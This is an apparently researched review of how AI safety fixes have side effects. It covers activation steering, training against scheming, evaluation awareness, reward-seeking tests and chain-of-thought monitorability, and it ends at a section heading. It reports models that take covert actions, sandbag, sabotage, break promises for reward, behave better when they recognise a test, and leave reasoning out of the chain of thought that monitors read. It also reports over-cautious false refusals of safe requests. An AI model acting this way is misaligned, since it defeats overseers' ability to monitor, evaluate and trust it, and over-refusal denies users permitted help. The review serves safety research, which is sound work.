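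In the real models, the cosine similarity between steering directions explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects, and its best variant reached 23%. Developers sometimes check that a new direction has little overlap with the refusal direction before using it. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between that overlap and the measured effect on refusals, so developers can't conclude from a low overlap that steering is safe.

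### Forecasting the side effects of steering

Ong and colleagues then tried to forecast the side effects from the unsteered model. For each model, they collected between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary responses and trained a probe rⱼ to predict the rating for each behaviour j. They also fitted a matrix W that predicts the activations four or five layers after the point of steering from those at that point. If vᵢ is the direction that steers behaviour i, the forecast for behaviour j is

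forecast = (Wvᵢ) · rⱼ

This is the overlap between a direction that changes the model and a direction that reads it, with W added to account for the layers in between. They compared the forecasts with the measured effects by rank correlation, using behaviours whose steering results they had held back:

| Basis of the forecast | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of steering directions | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
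| Probe applied to the steering direction | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
| Probe applied after the matrix W | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Probe applied to the actual change in activations | 0.327 | 0.447 | 0.343 |
| Measured effects of the most similar behaviour | 0.466 | 0.518 | 0.523 |

The forecasts in the third row beat cosine similarity in every model but are still weak. They are more useful for predicting the direction of a change than its size. Among the 10% of side effects forecast to be largest, the method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

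The size of a side effect depends mainly on which behaviour is affected. A list of the behaviours that had changed most when researchers steered other behaviours identified the largest side effects better than the forecast did. A company would need to run steering experiments to compile that list, but could reuse it for later fixes to the same model.

For the fourth row, Ong and colleagues steered the model and then applied the probes to the actual change in its activations. The probes were reasonably good at recognising these behaviours in ordinary text, but changes in their scores matched changes in judged behaviour only loosely. Part of the mismatch may arise because the probes have different scales. Still, an operator who monitors a model with a probe shouldn't assume that its score tracks a behaviour under steering just because it did so without steering.

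The judgements of behaviour are uncertain. A second language model agreed closely with the first (rank correlation 0.93), but blind human ratings reproduced its ordering for only four of 15 prominent behaviours. Some of the reported side effects may therefore be changes that language models can detect but people can't.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, asks a similar question about individual features from sparse autoencoders. The study measured the stability and collateral spread of 300 features in each of four models. Stability is how consistently a feature pushes the model's outputs in the same direction across different texts. Collateral spread is the number of later features that move by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the effect on the outputs. Duan then used a statistical model to predict both measures from properties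 available before steering, such as how close a feature's direction is to those of its neighbours.

To test the predictions, Duan steered new groups of 25 to 32 features that the model had ranked as clean or messy, using texts it had not seen:

| Model | Stability, clean / messy | Collateral spread, clean / messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.682 / 0.707 (not significant) |
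| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 / 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 / 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 / 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 / 0.281 |

In Llama, the largest of the four models, choosing features by this ranking cut collateral spread by about a quarter and left stability unchanged. In Gemma, the reduction was only 4%. Even the GPT-2 result for collateral spread, though significant by itself, was no longer significant after the strictest correction for the number of tests.

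The best predictor of how many later features a feature disturbed also differed between models. In GPT-2, features with crowded directions disturbed more later features (rank correlation 0.47), as one would expect if interference causes side effects. In Llama, the best predictor was the size of the feature's direct effect on the model's choice of next word. When Duan switched Llama to a dictionary four times as large, the ranking no longer reliably selected features with less collateral spread. A team would therefore have to refit and retest such a forecast for each model and dictionary. It would also have to check the model's actual behaviour, because a disturbed feature may not make a difference that users can see.

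Developers can also edit a model's weights directly, for instance to correct a fact. Duan notes that such edits have comparable side effects on knowledge and behaviour they were not meant to change. Neither forecasting method applies directly to these edits, because both start from one known direction in the activations, while a weight edit can move the activations differently for each input.

### Steering with less disturbance

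Developers can also try to steer in a way that disturbs less. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, fix how closely the steered activation must align with the target direction, keep its length unchanged, and then look for the activation that does the least damage. If Δ is the change in the activation, they define the damage as

damage = Δᵀ Σ Δ

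Σ is the second-moment matrix, the average of hhᵀ over a set of reference activations h. The damage is the average squared dot product between the change and the activations the model normally produces. Suppose the average squared activation is 4 along one axis and 0.1 along another, with no correlation between them. A shift of 0.5 causes damage of 4 × 0.5² = 1 along the first axis and 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025 along the second. If both shifts align equally well with the target, the method uses the second.

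Simply adding a direction to the activations does more damage. In Gemma-2-9B, it lowered accuracy on other tasks by 10% to 20% at the strengths needed for a 30% to 40% success rate. Nguyen and colleagues report up to 20% better accuracy at the same success rate with their method, which slowed the model by only 0.9% to 4%.

But the weighting seems to contribute little of that gain. An older method, Slerp, rotates the activation towards the target without changing its length and gives all other directions equal weight. Averaged over many steering strengths, the accuracy of the two methods differed by at most 0.33 percentage points in each of four models, with each method ahead in two. Steering success differed by at most 2.1 points, with the weighted method ahead in three models. So most of the benefit over simple addition probably comes from rotating the activation and preserving its length.

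Nguyen and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as their damage measure rose, with a correlation stronger than −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. The measure is therefore a useful warning of lost ability, but the correlation doesn't show that the weighting is right. The data points come from steering at different strengths, and stronger steering would lower accuracy while raising almost any measure of disturbance.

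The weighting could even be harmful for a company that also runs a probe. A probe for rare events may read a direction along which ordinary activations vary little, like the second axis in the example. The method puts only a small penalty on changes in that direction, so it may move the probe's score to protect abilities the model uses more often. However, the framework lets developers give chosen directions extra weight. Adding 10 to the second axis's value of 0.1 would raise the penalty for the same shift from 0.025 to about 2.5, and the method would then use the first axis instead.

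### Side effects of training against specific failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides a larger sample of fixes that change the weights. AI agents devised training methods against ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In the main experiments, each group of agents worked on one failure and proposed about 150 or more methods.

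One agent wrote up a fix for deception in a model that answered a factual question correctly on its own, but repeated a falsehood when the prompt applied pressure or contained a false claim. Training the model to ignore the added text could also teach it to ignore harmless additions, such as a request for a particular format. The agent therefore used pairs of examples that differed only in whether the added claim was true, and included examples in which the model had to follow formatting instructions. It also trained only the attention layers, to avoid disturbing factual knowledge that it expected to be stored elsewhere in the network.

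The main experiments checked for side effects on general knowledge, school arithmetic and instruction following. A method failed if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these lay entirely below the original model's interval. This test is lenient: on a 500-question benchmark with accuracy near 60%, each interval extends about 4.3 points either way, so a method could lower accuracy by 8 points and still pass. The experiments also didn't check whether fixing one failure made another worse.

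Fixes aimed at a single benchmark often failed even on similar benchmarks. One method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score on the benchmark it targeted, which tested resistance to prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text a model processes). On two other prompt injection benchmarks, it closed 2% of the gap and widened it by 12%. When Chen and colleagues ran three teams that each targeted one jailbreak benchmark, the average change on the benchmarks a team had not targeted was close to zero. For each team, one of those scores rose and two fell. An operator who used the targeted score to measure general resistance to jailbreaks would have seen progress that the other benchmarks did not confirm.

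Chen and colleagues also looked for trade-offs between failures by running agents for a week each on two larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. The agents had to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. An automated auditor held 548 adversarial conversations with each trained model, and a judge rated the results on the ten behaviours. The researchers also checked for incoherent text, false refusals and signs that the model recognised the test. They rejected any model that became significantly worse on any of these three checks or ten behaviours. They checked general ability as well.

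| | GLM-4-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models scored | 340 | 227 |
| Improved on all ten behaviours | 116 | 141 |
| Slightly or significantly worse on help with harmful requests | 135 | 51 |
| Rejected for a significant decline in one of the ten | 2 | 0 |
| Rejected for more false refusals, alone or with other faults | 69 | 84 |
| Rejected for any reason | 73 | 90 |

Help with harmful requests got worse more often than any other behaviour, but there were almost no significant declines in any of the ten. Many of the small declines may be noise. The results are encouraging evidence that reducing one kind of harm need not increase another, but the agents were trying to improve all ten behaviours, so a developer who trained against only one could still see the others get worse.

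The main side effect was reduced helpfulness. On a combined measure of how much of the gap to perfect behaviour was closed, the best accepted version of GLM scored 21.6 and the best rejected version scored 48.0. The rejected version was better on nine of the ten behaviours, but it refused safe requests too often. In the jailbreak runs, methods rejected for false refusals closed 80% of the gap on HarmBench on average, compared with 29% for accepted methods, and one method left a model that complied with only 6% of benign requests. A company that chose among these fixes by safety scores alone would have picked the models its users would find least helpful.

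Even the accepted models may have become slightly more prone to false refusals. On a scale from 1 to 10, the original GLM scored 1.011 for false refusals, with an upper confidence limit of 1.024. The best accepted version scored 1.047, with a lower confidence limit of 1.024, so it only just passed. If the company compared each new model only with the previous one, a small rise could pass this check at every update. Comparing every version with the original as well would make the accumulated change easier to detect.

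## Can a safety fix change how a model behaves in the tests that grade it?

If a model recognises a behavioural test and behaves differently as a result, its score is weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. They usually look for it in the model's chain of thought, and call it verbalised when it appears there in remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment". Less often, they look for signs of it in the model's activations.

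Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tasks it treats as real and in 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 20% of its tests, its measured misbehaviour rate is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2%. If it recognises 70% of them after a fix, the measured rate falls to 3.7%, but the rate on real tasks is still 10%. A safety fix could plausibly have this effect, since the scenarios used in safety training tend to resemble those in safety tests.

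### Training models not to act covertly

OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research looked for this problem in a joint study (OpenAI, *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, 2025; Apollo Research, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, 2025). They studied scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The researchers didn't think current models were capable of the most worrying forms of scheming, so they measured covert actions, which they define as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. For example, a model might claim to have finished work it hadn't done, or deliberately underperform on a test (sandbagging).

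The fix was deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written rules before it acts. The rules prohibit covert actions and strategic deception, and require the model to refuse and report the problem if it can't comply. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that a grader, usually an automated one, scores highly. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*, the training data also included examples meant to prevent excessive refusals.

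The training environments covered only one kind of covert action, secretly breaking rules. The 26 evaluations covered many more, including sabotage, sandbagging and cheating for a higher score, in over 180 environments ranging from software engineering to corporate work and games. Different researchers had built them independently of the training environments.

| | o3, before → after | o4-mini, before → after |
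|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13.0% → 0.4% | 8.7% → 0.3% |
| Verbalised evaluation awareness | 2.3% → 4.5% | 0.9% → 5.5% |

Covert actions became about 30 times rarer, but some serious failures remained. Sometimes the model never mentioned the rules, and sometimes it discussed them and acted covertly anyway. Very rarely, it made up principles or badly misrepresented the real ones.

The researchers also gave a version of o4-mini the hidden goal of sabotaging a successor called "GPT-5", then applied the same fix. The fix suppressed most of the sabotage, but further adversarial testing found cases where the model pursued the goal. In another experiment, they followed the fix with more training on capabilities such as coding, and the rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%.

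### Removing and inserting thoughts about tests

In one test, o3 had to grade a transcript of itself sandbagging, after reading that it would not be deployed if the sandbagging were discovered. It sometimes graded the transcript honestly only because it had identified the situation as a test of its alignment. An evaluator who saw only the grade would have counted it as evidence of honesty.

To test whether awareness of being evaluated caused the good behaviour or merely occurred alongside it, the researchers edited o3's chain of thought. Covert actions became more common when they removed reasoning about evaluation and less common when they inserted such reasoning from other transcripts.

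Neither edit determined the outcome every time. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) suggests that the model may be weighing several goals, or that deleting the visible remarks leaves some awareness elsewhere in the model. The inserted text may also do more than indicate a test. A remark about how the answer will be scored could remind the model of rules that it would also follow in ordinary use if reminded of them.

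### How much of the improvement could awareness explain?

Going by the published rates, the increase in verbalised awareness can explain only part of the improvement. In o3, verbalised awareness appeared in 2.2 more samples per 100 after the fix. Even if all of these samples would otherwise have contained a covert action, they would account for 2.2 points of the 12.6-point fall in the covert action rate, or about a sixth. On the same assumption, the increase in o4-mini would account for 4.6 of 8.4 points, a little over half. If these samples would otherwise have contained covert actions no more often than average, they would explain only about 0.3 points in o3 and 0.4 in o4-mini.

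So the rise in verbalised awareness probably explains little of the improvement, at least in o3. Awareness that a model doesn't write down could explain more, but these rates don't measure it.

OpenAI also tested the fix on Chat Deception, an internal evaluation built from conversations representative of real use. Deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, a 55% reduction, compared with 97% for covert actions in the 26 evaluations. OpenAI names awareness as one possible reason for the difference but says it doesn't fully understand the cause. Chat Deception also uses different methods from the 26 evaluations. The result is encouraging in one respect, because deception fell even on prompts that look like ordinary conversations.

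### Awareness can rise without any safety training

Other kinds of training can also raise awareness. The researchers compared an early and a late checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from a capabilities RL run with no safety training. Verbalised awareness in alignment tests rose from 2.0% to 20.6%, a much larger increase than the fix produced. Removing examples of awareness from the training data may not prevent such increases. Hobbhahn says the team filtered them out at an early stage of the anti-scheming training, and awareness still rose.

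*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines the capability run, part of o3's training, in more detail. The paper uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. A model is metagaming if it reasons that a hidden test may check its code or that somebody may be monitoring its actions, even if it never decides whether it is in a test. A metagaming model may guess wrongly what the grader rewards.

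Metagaming increased during capability training in both alignment tests and difficult engineering tasks. It also rose in a test where the length of the chain of thought stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. More metagaming didn't reliably improve behaviour. In a survey that tempted the model to give false answers to a safety board, the model reasoned more about oversight, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started.

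The figures from OpenAI's alignment blog compare the late capability checkpoint with the released o3, which had also gone through alignment training:

| Test | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | – |
| Sandbagging on questions, no goal given | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

In the sandbagging test, the model learns that a high score will block its deployment. Metagaming and misaligned actions both increased in this test, so more reasoning about oversight did not mean a better safety result. In the log test, both nearly disappeared. The model may have learned to behave well for the intended reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its metagaming. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which.

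Metagaming was much rarer in ordinary use than in the tests. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations sampled from internal traffic on Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns. The methods differ too much to compare these rates exactly with those from the tests, but the gap is large enough to matter if metagaming changes what a model does.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

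*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) directly tests how a model would act if it expected its grader to reward something else, which counting remarks in the chain of thought can't show. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

They begin with a harmless choice, such as single or double quotation marks in computer code. They fine-tune one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents in which the grader prefers double marks and users prefer single ones. A second copy trains on documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is

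grader gap = share of double marks in copy 1 − share of double marks in copy 2

If 70% of the first copy's programs use double marks and 30% of the second copy's do, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. If the model follows the users instead, the gap is negative. (For their main comparisons, the researchers convert the shares to log-odds, so that features which are already very common or very rare don't distort the result.)

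The documents have to contrast the grader's preference with someone else's. In early experiments they described only one party's preference, and a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership inferred that the leadership shared it. Stating the preference in the prompt is also unreliable, since GPT-5.5 treated such a prompt as a test and wrote the code that users preferred.

For a test of honesty, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs but leaders who want honesty, or the reverse. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then could not finish the task without it.

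| o3 checkpoint | Promises broken, grader rewards completion | Promises broken, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in capability training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in capability training | 87% | 9% |

Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time. Changing only its beliefs about the grader and the leadership lowered this to 9%, although the leadership in that version wanted the task finished. A safety fix that taught a model only that graders now reward honesty could improve the score by a similar amount, but the improvement might not last where the model expected no grading.

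The measure also gave the expected result for models with known behavior. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports a much smaller change in a second model, Kimi K2.5, which seemed to have learned cheating less thoroughly.

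The method fine-tunes the model it measures, which has side effects. Some copies produced garbled text, which the researchers discarded. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced broken promises, probably by drawing attention to honesty. Comparing two copies cancels out much of these side effects. The o3 checkpoints also came from before safety training, so the results show that capability training can make a model more sensitive to its grader, but they don't show that a safety fix does.

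### What developers reported in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, links awareness to alignment training more directly than later cards do. According to Hobbhahn, Anthropic found internal features that had become more prominent during alignment training, several of which responded to fake or suspicious content. Steering against some of these features reduced verbalised awareness and increased misaligned behaviour. Steering has wide side effects, so this isn't clean proof of cause, and Hobbhahn says questions about causality remain.

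Anthropic repeated this kind of experiment for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, steering again lowered verbalised awareness of being tested and moderately raised misaligned behaviour, while steering in random directions had much smaller effects. The steered model misbehaved more than the unsteered Opus 4.5 but less than Sonnet 4.5. This suggests that awareness explained some of the good test result, but not all of the improvement over Sonnet 4.5.

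Two later cards discuss models' awareness of graders during training. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor on Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased over training, and steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward.

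By November 2026, Anthropic had found signs that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the model's card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported more signs of awareness than in GPT-6 Astra and similar results on most alignment tests. Many things change between releases, so neither comparison shows that a safety fix caused the increase.

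The measured gap between two models can change when they are told that a task is a test. In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The newer model's advantage therefore grew from 23 to 46 percentage points. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison uses a single environment.

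### When models do worse in the test

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring and adversarial audits. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study behind this approach. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' behavior in a test of whether they respect warnings with their behavior in similar situations from real use of Codex.

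All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They said they thought they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Their beliefs about what the test measured seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but in 22.8% when they thought they had to resist malicious instructions hidden in the text, which gave them reason to distrust the warning.

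A fix could therefore raise this score just by making models guess the purpose correctly. If the guess caused the whole difference, moving 10% of attempts from the wrong guess to the right one would add almost four points without changing how the models behave in real use. But the guesses were not randomly assigned, and the researchers caution that their test cases only approximately matched real ones.

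### Telling a shift from noise

Test scores also vary between training runs for reasons unrelated to awareness. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two collections of general instructions with no safety-related questions. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which control chance elements of training such as the order of examples. They gave the models 440 unsafe requests and measured the share that each model fulfilled.

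In the most extreme case, Llama models trained on the same data for the same time fulfilled from 73% to 82% of the requests, depending on the random seed. On a test of this size, random word choice alone should typically spread five scores by no more than about 5 points, so differences in training probably contributed. Repeated tests of a single model also tended to vary more after fine-tuning than before. A fix can make a test score less precise even if the average stays the same.

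How a model is tested adds further uncertainty. Fraser and colleagues found that raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, increased the average score for the Llama models but had no clear effect on the Mistral ones. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) shows that conclusions about fine-tuning can also change with the benchmark and the evaluator that judges the answers.

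Fraser and colleagues found both noise, which moves the score up in some runs and down in others, and a systematic shift, which moves it the same way in nearly all runs. Fine-tuning on either dataset made both open models substantially more harmful. Harmfulness increased much less when they trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions, which suggests that the shift came from the new content of the data and not from fine-tuning itself.

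Averaging over five training runs cuts the random error by a bit more than half, but it doesn't correct for evaluation awareness. If a fix makes a model recognise the test in every run, all five scores will be misleading in the same way. Repeating the test can only show that the score really changed. To find out whether awareness changed it, researchers have to vary how recognisable the test is, or what the model believes about its grader, as in the experiments with edited reasoning and invented documents.

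The fall in covert actions from 13.0% to 0.4% is far too large to be explained by the variation between seeds that Fraser and colleagues saw, and o4-mini showed nearly the same drop. But metagaming on the impossible coding task fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%, which is less than half the spread between Fraser and colleagues' most different seeds. Their models and test were different, so this comparison is only a rough guide, but a single training run is weak evidence that alignment training caused a change of that size.

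## Can correcting a model's answers change what its written reasoning shows?

Suppose the company with the over-cautious chatbot moves to a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The company trains it with reinforcement learning, using a grader that reads only the answers and deducts points for needless warnings. Before training, the model's reasoning often contained remarks such as "this could be a request for malware", and a monitor used them to find borderline requests. After training, the answers contain fewer warnings, as intended, but the reasoning may also contain fewer of those remarks, even though the grader never read it.

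Developers monitor the chain of thought because a model's actions often don't reveal why it took them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the example of a model that does badly on an important evaluation, where it is hard to tell from the model's actions alone whether it lacked the ability or underperformed on purpose. The chain of thought can help settle this. Guan, Wang and colleagues found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that monitors that read only the chain of thought did clearly better than monitors that read only actions and answers.

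Many developers avoid grading the reasoning itself. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, write that OpenAI aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure on chains of thought. If a grader deducted points whenever a model wrote that it was about to cheat, the model could avoid the penalty by cheating without writing that it would. The cheating would continue but the evidence used to monitor it would disappear, much as frozen probes stopped detecting harmful responses when researchers used the probes' scores as a penalty. Leaving the reasoning ungraded doesn't fully prevent this loss of evidence, though.

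### How a penalty on answers reaches the reasoning

In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) define feedback spillover as changes in a model's reasoning that come from grading its answers. They derive the effect from the policy gradient, the rule this kind of training uses to change the model's weights.

Given a prompt x, the model writes reasoning c and then an answer y. Let π(c | x) be the probability of the reasoning, and π(y | x, c) the probability of the answer after that reasoning. The reward is T(y) − P(y), where T is 1 if the answer solves the task and P is the penalty for some unwanted property of the answer. To raise the average reward, training moves the weights along the average of

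[T(y) − P(y)] × [∇log π(c | x) + ∇log π(y | x, c)]

Each ∇log term is the direction in the weights that raises the probability of that piece of text fastest.

The formula multiplies the penalty by both terms, including the one for the reasoning, so reasoning that tends to precede penalised answers becomes less probable. Suppose the chatbot always earns one point for solving its task and loses one point when its answer contains a needless warning. After reasoning that mentions a safety doubt, 80% of its answers contain a warning, and after reasoning without the doubt, 20% do. The average reward is then 0.2 with the doubt and 0.8 without it. Training will favour reasoning without the doubt, even though the grader never reads the reasoning. Drori and colleagues call this conditional feedback spillover.

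In this example, the pressure would stop once the model learned to leave out the warning after either kind of reasoning, because both kinds would then earn 1 point. How much the reasoning changes may therefore depend on how quickly the answers change.

Spillover can also happen without that term, because the same weights write the reasoning and the answer. Penalising an answer moves the weights by −ηP(y)∇log π(y | x, c), where η is the step size. By the same estimate as for a probe's score, this changes the log-probability of some other reasoning c′ on another prompt x′ by about

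−ηP(y) ∇log π(c′ | x′) · ∇log π(y | x, c)

A model that learns not to write a certain word in its answers may learn not to write it anywhere. Drori and colleagues call this parametric feedback spillover.

Drori and colleagues propose a remedy for each cause. Reward targeting removes the penalty from the term for the reasoning, so only the task reward reinforces the reasoning. In the example, both kinds of reasoning would then earn 1 point from the start. "Mind & face", Daniel Kokotajlo's idea, uses one model to write the reasoning and another to write the answer, so a penalty on the answer can't change the reasoning through shared weights. Reward targeting alone leaves the weights shared, and mind & face alone leaves the penalty in the reasoning model's reward, so they also tried the two together.

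### Three tasks with penalised answers

The experiments used open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Drori and colleagues never trained against the monitor that read the reasoning, and they averaged each result over ten runs.

In one task, Qwen3-8B had to solve a reasoning problem and submit its answer to a Python script that checked it. The researchers had randomised the correct answer, so the model could reliably succeed only by reading the answer in the script. In some runs, they penalised outputs that contained the word "verifier", the prompt's name for the script. In others, they penalised outputs that a language model judged to be about reading the script's code.

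In another task, Qwen3-4B received questions with a hint such as "My professor told me the correct answer is...". The correct answers were again random, so the model needed the hint to get them right. The penalty applied to answers that mentioned the hint. In the remaining task, Qwen-14B had to factor the derivative of a polynomial and was penalised for writing the derivative in fully expanded form.

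| Task | Reasoning after training with the penalty | Result with both remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in a script | Fewer mentions of reading the script, though the model nearly always submitted the right answer | No spillover, and a high training reward |
| Factoring a derivative | The expanded derivative disappeared | Most of it came back, at the same training reward |
| Question with a hint | Far fewer mentions of the hint, though the model still took its answers from it | About as many mentions as without a penalty, but a training reward close to zero |

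The remedies did not help with the hints. Either one alone kept the reasoning informative but lowered the training reward. Using both reduced the reward to nearly zero, which means that the model either answered wrongly or kept incurring the penalty, so the fix itself had failed.

The derivative task is harder to interpret than the other two. The prompt included examples that used the product rule, which doesn't require the expanded derivative. The model didn't use this method before training. If it started using it during training, the expanded derivative would be missing from its reasoning because the model no longer computed it, and the monitor would correctly find nothing. In the script and hint tasks, the correct answers show that the model was still doing what no longer appeared in its reasoning.

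The models could do all of the lost reasoning without writing it down. They sometimes left out a step or claimed to have used one method when they had clearly used another. Drori and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict earlier findings that models keep writing the reasoning they need to complete a task.

They also report that they didn't have to search for settings that produced spillover. Whenever the penalised property became rarer in the outputs and the task reward rose, the monitor also found less of it in the reasoning. They conclude that training on outputs generally has this effect. Three artificial tasks on fairly small models aren't enough to establish that, or to estimate how large the effect would be in a commercial model, but the results do show that training can change the reasoning even when no grader reads it.

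### How researchers measure monitorability

Guan and colleagues define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of a model's actions, such as whether it cheated. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model. For example, a monitor that can't read French can't use reasoning written in French, even if that reasoning is accurate.

Monitorability is a weaker standard than faithfulness, which would require the written reasoning to reflect all of the model's computation. For example, a model doing a long multiplication may never write that 2 × 2 = 4, but Guan and colleagues explain that a monitor can still follow the calculation if it can supply that fact itself.

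They score monitors by

g-mean² = true-positive rate × true-negative rate

The true-negative rate is the share of innocent cases that the monitor leaves unflagged. A monitor that flagged cases by tossing a coin would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

This score doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is. Suppose both of a monitor's rates are 0.99, and a fix reduces cheating from half of all cases to 1% of them. About half of the monitor's alarms are now false because so little cheating is left. F1, a common measure that combines the share of cheating caught with the share of alarms that are correct, falls from 0.99 to 0.66, while g-mean² stays at 0.98. Judged by F1, the fix would seem to have damaged the monitor, even though it only made the model behave better.

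To score a monitor, researchers have to know what the model really did. Guan and colleagues use three kinds of test for this:

- Outcome-property tests use behaviour that the result gives away. If a coding task is impossible and the model's code still passes the checks, the model must have cheated.
- Process tests use mathematics and physics problems with only a few known solutions. When the model gets the right answer, the monitor should find one of those solutions in its reasoning.
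- Intervention tests change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer.

Intervention tests need more care, because a model might have chosen the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it picks a given option 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time when a hint points to that option. The hint then accounts for at least 60 of the 85 percentage points, or about 71% of the answers that match the hint, but we can't tell which answers it changed. A monitor therefore gets a full sensitivity score if it attributes at least 71% of the matching answers to the hint, and a proportionally lower score if it attributes fewer.

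Even when a hint has no real effect, chance will produce a small positive difference about half the time, and the monitor will appear to miss an influence that never existed. The April 2026 release, which made most of the datasets and the scoring code public, added a filter to reduce this problem. The researchers sample 30 responses with the intervention and 30 without it, and use 60% of them to decide whether the effect is distinguishable from chance. They score the monitor only on the remaining 40%, so the same chance variation can't both qualify a problem for the test and inflate its result.

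Monitorability on a test of deliberate underperformance had seemed to fall during the training of OpenAI's o3, but the filter changed that finding. With the filter applied, fewer than 10% of the problems still showed a reliable effect after about 600 training steps. The model had largely stopped underperforming in response to the prompt, so there was almost nothing for a monitor to detect. A successful fix can leave any test of this type with too little of the behaviour to detect, so developers can't tell whether the monitor would notice if it returned.

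To see whether their tests could detect real damage, Guan and colleagues trained models about the size of o4-mini to write less useful reasoning. They rewarded one model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its monitorability dropped sharply, mostly because it wrote much less, sometimes only a single filler word such as "Weasel". They penalised another model only for mentioning three topics, including reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Its monitorability fell on just one of 13 evaluations, probably because the topics seldom came up in training. Training that targets only a small part of the reasoning can therefore leave the average score almost unchanged.

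The same paper has the best evidence that ordinary training need not do much harm to monitorability, though the sample is small, with only two training runs at one company. Guan and colleagues measured early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max throughout reinforcement learning. Average monitorability rose at first and then mostly held steady, apart from a considerable drop midway through the Codex run, and it tended to rise and fall with the length of the reasoning. They acknowledge that pressure on answers can spill over into the reasoning, but any spillover in these runs was too small or too narrow to lower the average for long.

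### When graders received the reasoning by accident

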